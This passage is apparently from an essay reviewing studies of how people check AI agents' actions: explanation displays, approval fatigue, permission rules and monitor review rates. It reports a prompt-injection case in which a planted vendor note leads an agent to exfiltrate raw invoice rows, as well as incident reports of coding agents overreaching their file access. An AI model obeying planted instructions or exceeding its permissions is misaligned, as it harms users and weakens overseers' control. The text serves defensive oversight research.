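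Thirteen people then classified four alerts in each of three conditions. Only one of them had used an intrusion detection system before.

| Features on the screen | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.4% | 187 |
| Only those that ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see the rest | 65.4% | 183 |

Participants reported using the SHAP explanations in all three conditions, so the experiment tested the selection of features rather than the charts. Participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 with the selected features than with all of them. Seven of those came from a single type of alert, which the classifier had got wrong with low confidence. None of the 13 participants classified it correctly with all the features on screen, but 7 did with the selection. The advantage disappeared when participants could call up the remaining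 features, but that condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

The alerts came from datasets with 83 and 47 features, so there was a lot to leave out, whereas the export has only five. A reviewer of the export might gain more from the mean, median and most common value of each feature in past data, which Singh and colleagues also showed on screen. Those figures appeared in every condition, so their effect is unknown.

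In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 alerts, four per style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. A confidence display showed how sure the AI was. A rationale gave the AI's reasoning in two or three sentences. A counterfactual described what would have changed the result, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed the confidence and let people open a rationale.

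| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Counterfactual and hybrid rationales led to significantly better decisions than the other two styles, but counterfactuals were the most tiring to use. Novices tended to accept the rationales uncritically.

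The study had no condition without an explanation, so even the hybrid might be no better than a bare alert. None of the explanation styles included a list of feature contributions. I also have some doubts about the statistics. With four alerts per style, a single answer moves a person's score by 25 points. With ordinary chance variation in such coarse data, these averages would give an F statistic of around 3, but Rajhans reports 18.4. That is possible if nearly everyone got the same alerts right, but the ranking should be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

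A counterfactual explanation is easy to write for the export. An alert could read, "With the company's own server as the destination, this call would have scored 0.58 and gone through." The reviewer can understand this without knowing what a Shapley value is.

### Checking an agent's work

A security alert usually stands on its own, while an agent's action is one step in a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people find mistakes in such tasks. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent browses the web while a person watches its plan, actions and screenshots.

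In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. People found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

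The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had met and stated the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
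| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. The reasons people gave are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A plausible list of attributions could mislead reviewers in the same way.

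For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which they don't consider meaningful, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. People who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This resembles the fraud experiments, in which explanations raised confidence more reliably than accuracy.

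Participants particularly liked seeing what the agent had assumed or failed to find, which an attribution can't show. A line such as "No request for this export in the log" would be useful to the reviewer, but software would have to search the log to produce it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision to approve or deny an action. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

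Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each saw one of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The plain prompt described the action briefly. The detailed prompt added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log added the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log, but it highlighted the relevant earlier steps and connected them to the pending action in one statement, which began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It didn't state whether this broke the user's instruction.

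| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Accuracy | Questions about the action answered correctly | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from extra facts. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. It was another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were rearranged, or 7.9 after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Even if all decisions were independent, a study would need about 460 unsafe requests per display to detect a drop of this size reliably,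 and this one had 120.

The evidence for a gain in speed over the log was slightly stronger, at 5.4 seconds with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display, so a single sentence may not convey a long chain well enough.

Suppose these rates held for the 108 flagged actions described earlier, 8 of them wrong and 100 harmless. With plain prompts, a reviewer would let through about 4.4 of the wrong actions and stop 8.3 of the harmless ones. With the consequence display, the reviewer would let through about 1.9 and stop 14.2. At the median times, reviewing with the display would take about an hour instead of half an hour. The display would be worth using for exports of customer records but not for routine messages. Real reviewers might approve more of both kinds of action, though, because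 they would see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did.

A consequence statement can also be wrong or missing. The statements in the experiment were all correct, but in a separate test, the software behind them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements may not search the log for violations the software missed.

### Approval fatigue

The volunteers in that study made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. People who supervise coding agents may face hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so a dangerous request is more likely to get through. The paper models this effect, usually called approval fatigue, but doesn't measure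 it in people.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt contained too little information (some reports belong to both groups). The counts don't show how often review fails, because people don't report the mistakes that reviewers catch.

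The uninformative prompts showed a command instead of its effects. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on provisional copies and then showing the user which files it changed. In tests with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three still needed the user's decision. The method would cut the number of prompts, but a reviewer would still have to judge the export call before it runs, because nobody can take back records that have reached a stranger's server.

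Approvals by tired reviewers can also corrupt the data that a system learns from. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a developer retrains an anomaly detector on approved actions, careless approvals will gradually make bad actions look normal.

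Sending people fewer requests, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action, and another had a model review the actions. The third group first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

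The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person. But the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people had to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than with the model. Setting up the rules also took time, so the total time people spent wasn't reliably shorter.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. The number of rules implies a group of 35, who faced 245 overreaching actions in total. People approved 133 of these actions and rules allowed another 15, so 148 went ahead. Fewer prompts therefore did not lead to more careful answers. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected and looked less closely, but Yan compared the three designs as a whole, so can't isolate the cause. Eighteen actions are also too few to tire people as a long working day would.

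According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI agents often review flagged cases first. An operator at that scale has more to gain from choosing the right 50 transcripts than from improving the explanations attached to them.

### Five ways to show the same export

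In the study by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners based their decisions on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. A feature attribution covers little of this. The table shows five versions of the alert for the 4,000-record export, using an invented company rule and search results that are also invented.

| Form | The alert | Closest test with people |
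|---|---|---|
| Rarity by feature | "Score 0.76. The record count raised it by 27% and the new destination by a further 18%." | Fraud and alert classifiers, not anomaly scores of agent actions |
| Normal range | "Records read: 4,000. Usually under 60; largest so far 900. Destination: used for the first time." | On screen in every ContextBuddy condition, so never tested separately |
| Consequence | "This call will copy 4,000 customers' records to a new storage address. You cannot undo it." | Hossain and colleagues: fewer unsafe approvals than with a log, but the difference is uncertain |
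| Rule at stake | "Customer data may go only to storage on the approved register." | Hossain and colleagues, but only together with a log |
| Record to check | "Register of approved storage: address not listed. Request for this export: none found. Open both." | Logs and screenshots in the studies of agents, always with other information |

The first four alerts would be the same whether the manager or the thief made the export, so only a record can distinguish the two cases. The record is also the easiest to verify, which matters if explanations help mainly by making an answer easier to check. If the search finds no record, the reviewer will have to call the manager.

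The normal range seems better than rarity by feature for a row with so few features. It shows why the action is unusual in units the reviewer understands, and it doesn't depend on how an attribution method splits credit between the record count and the file size. With 80 or 280 features, the ranges would fill the screen, so software could use the attributions to choose five or six to display. The ContextBuddy result gives some support for showing a short selection, although ContextBuddy based its selection on past investigations, not on SHAP.

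A consequence and a rule work best when shown together, because the reviewer has to compare them. But someone has to write the rule, and software has to work out the consequence from the log. An attribution needs neither step, which is probably why a company like CrowdStrike can offer one for every alert.

A direct test of attributions could borrow its design from Hossain and colleagues. Two groups of reviewers would see the same tool calls, anomaly scores and normal ranges, and one group would also see each feature's share of the score. Most calls in the queue would be harmless. Managers would have ordered most of the exports, but planted instructions would have caused a few. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, and record how often reviewers opened the register before deciding.
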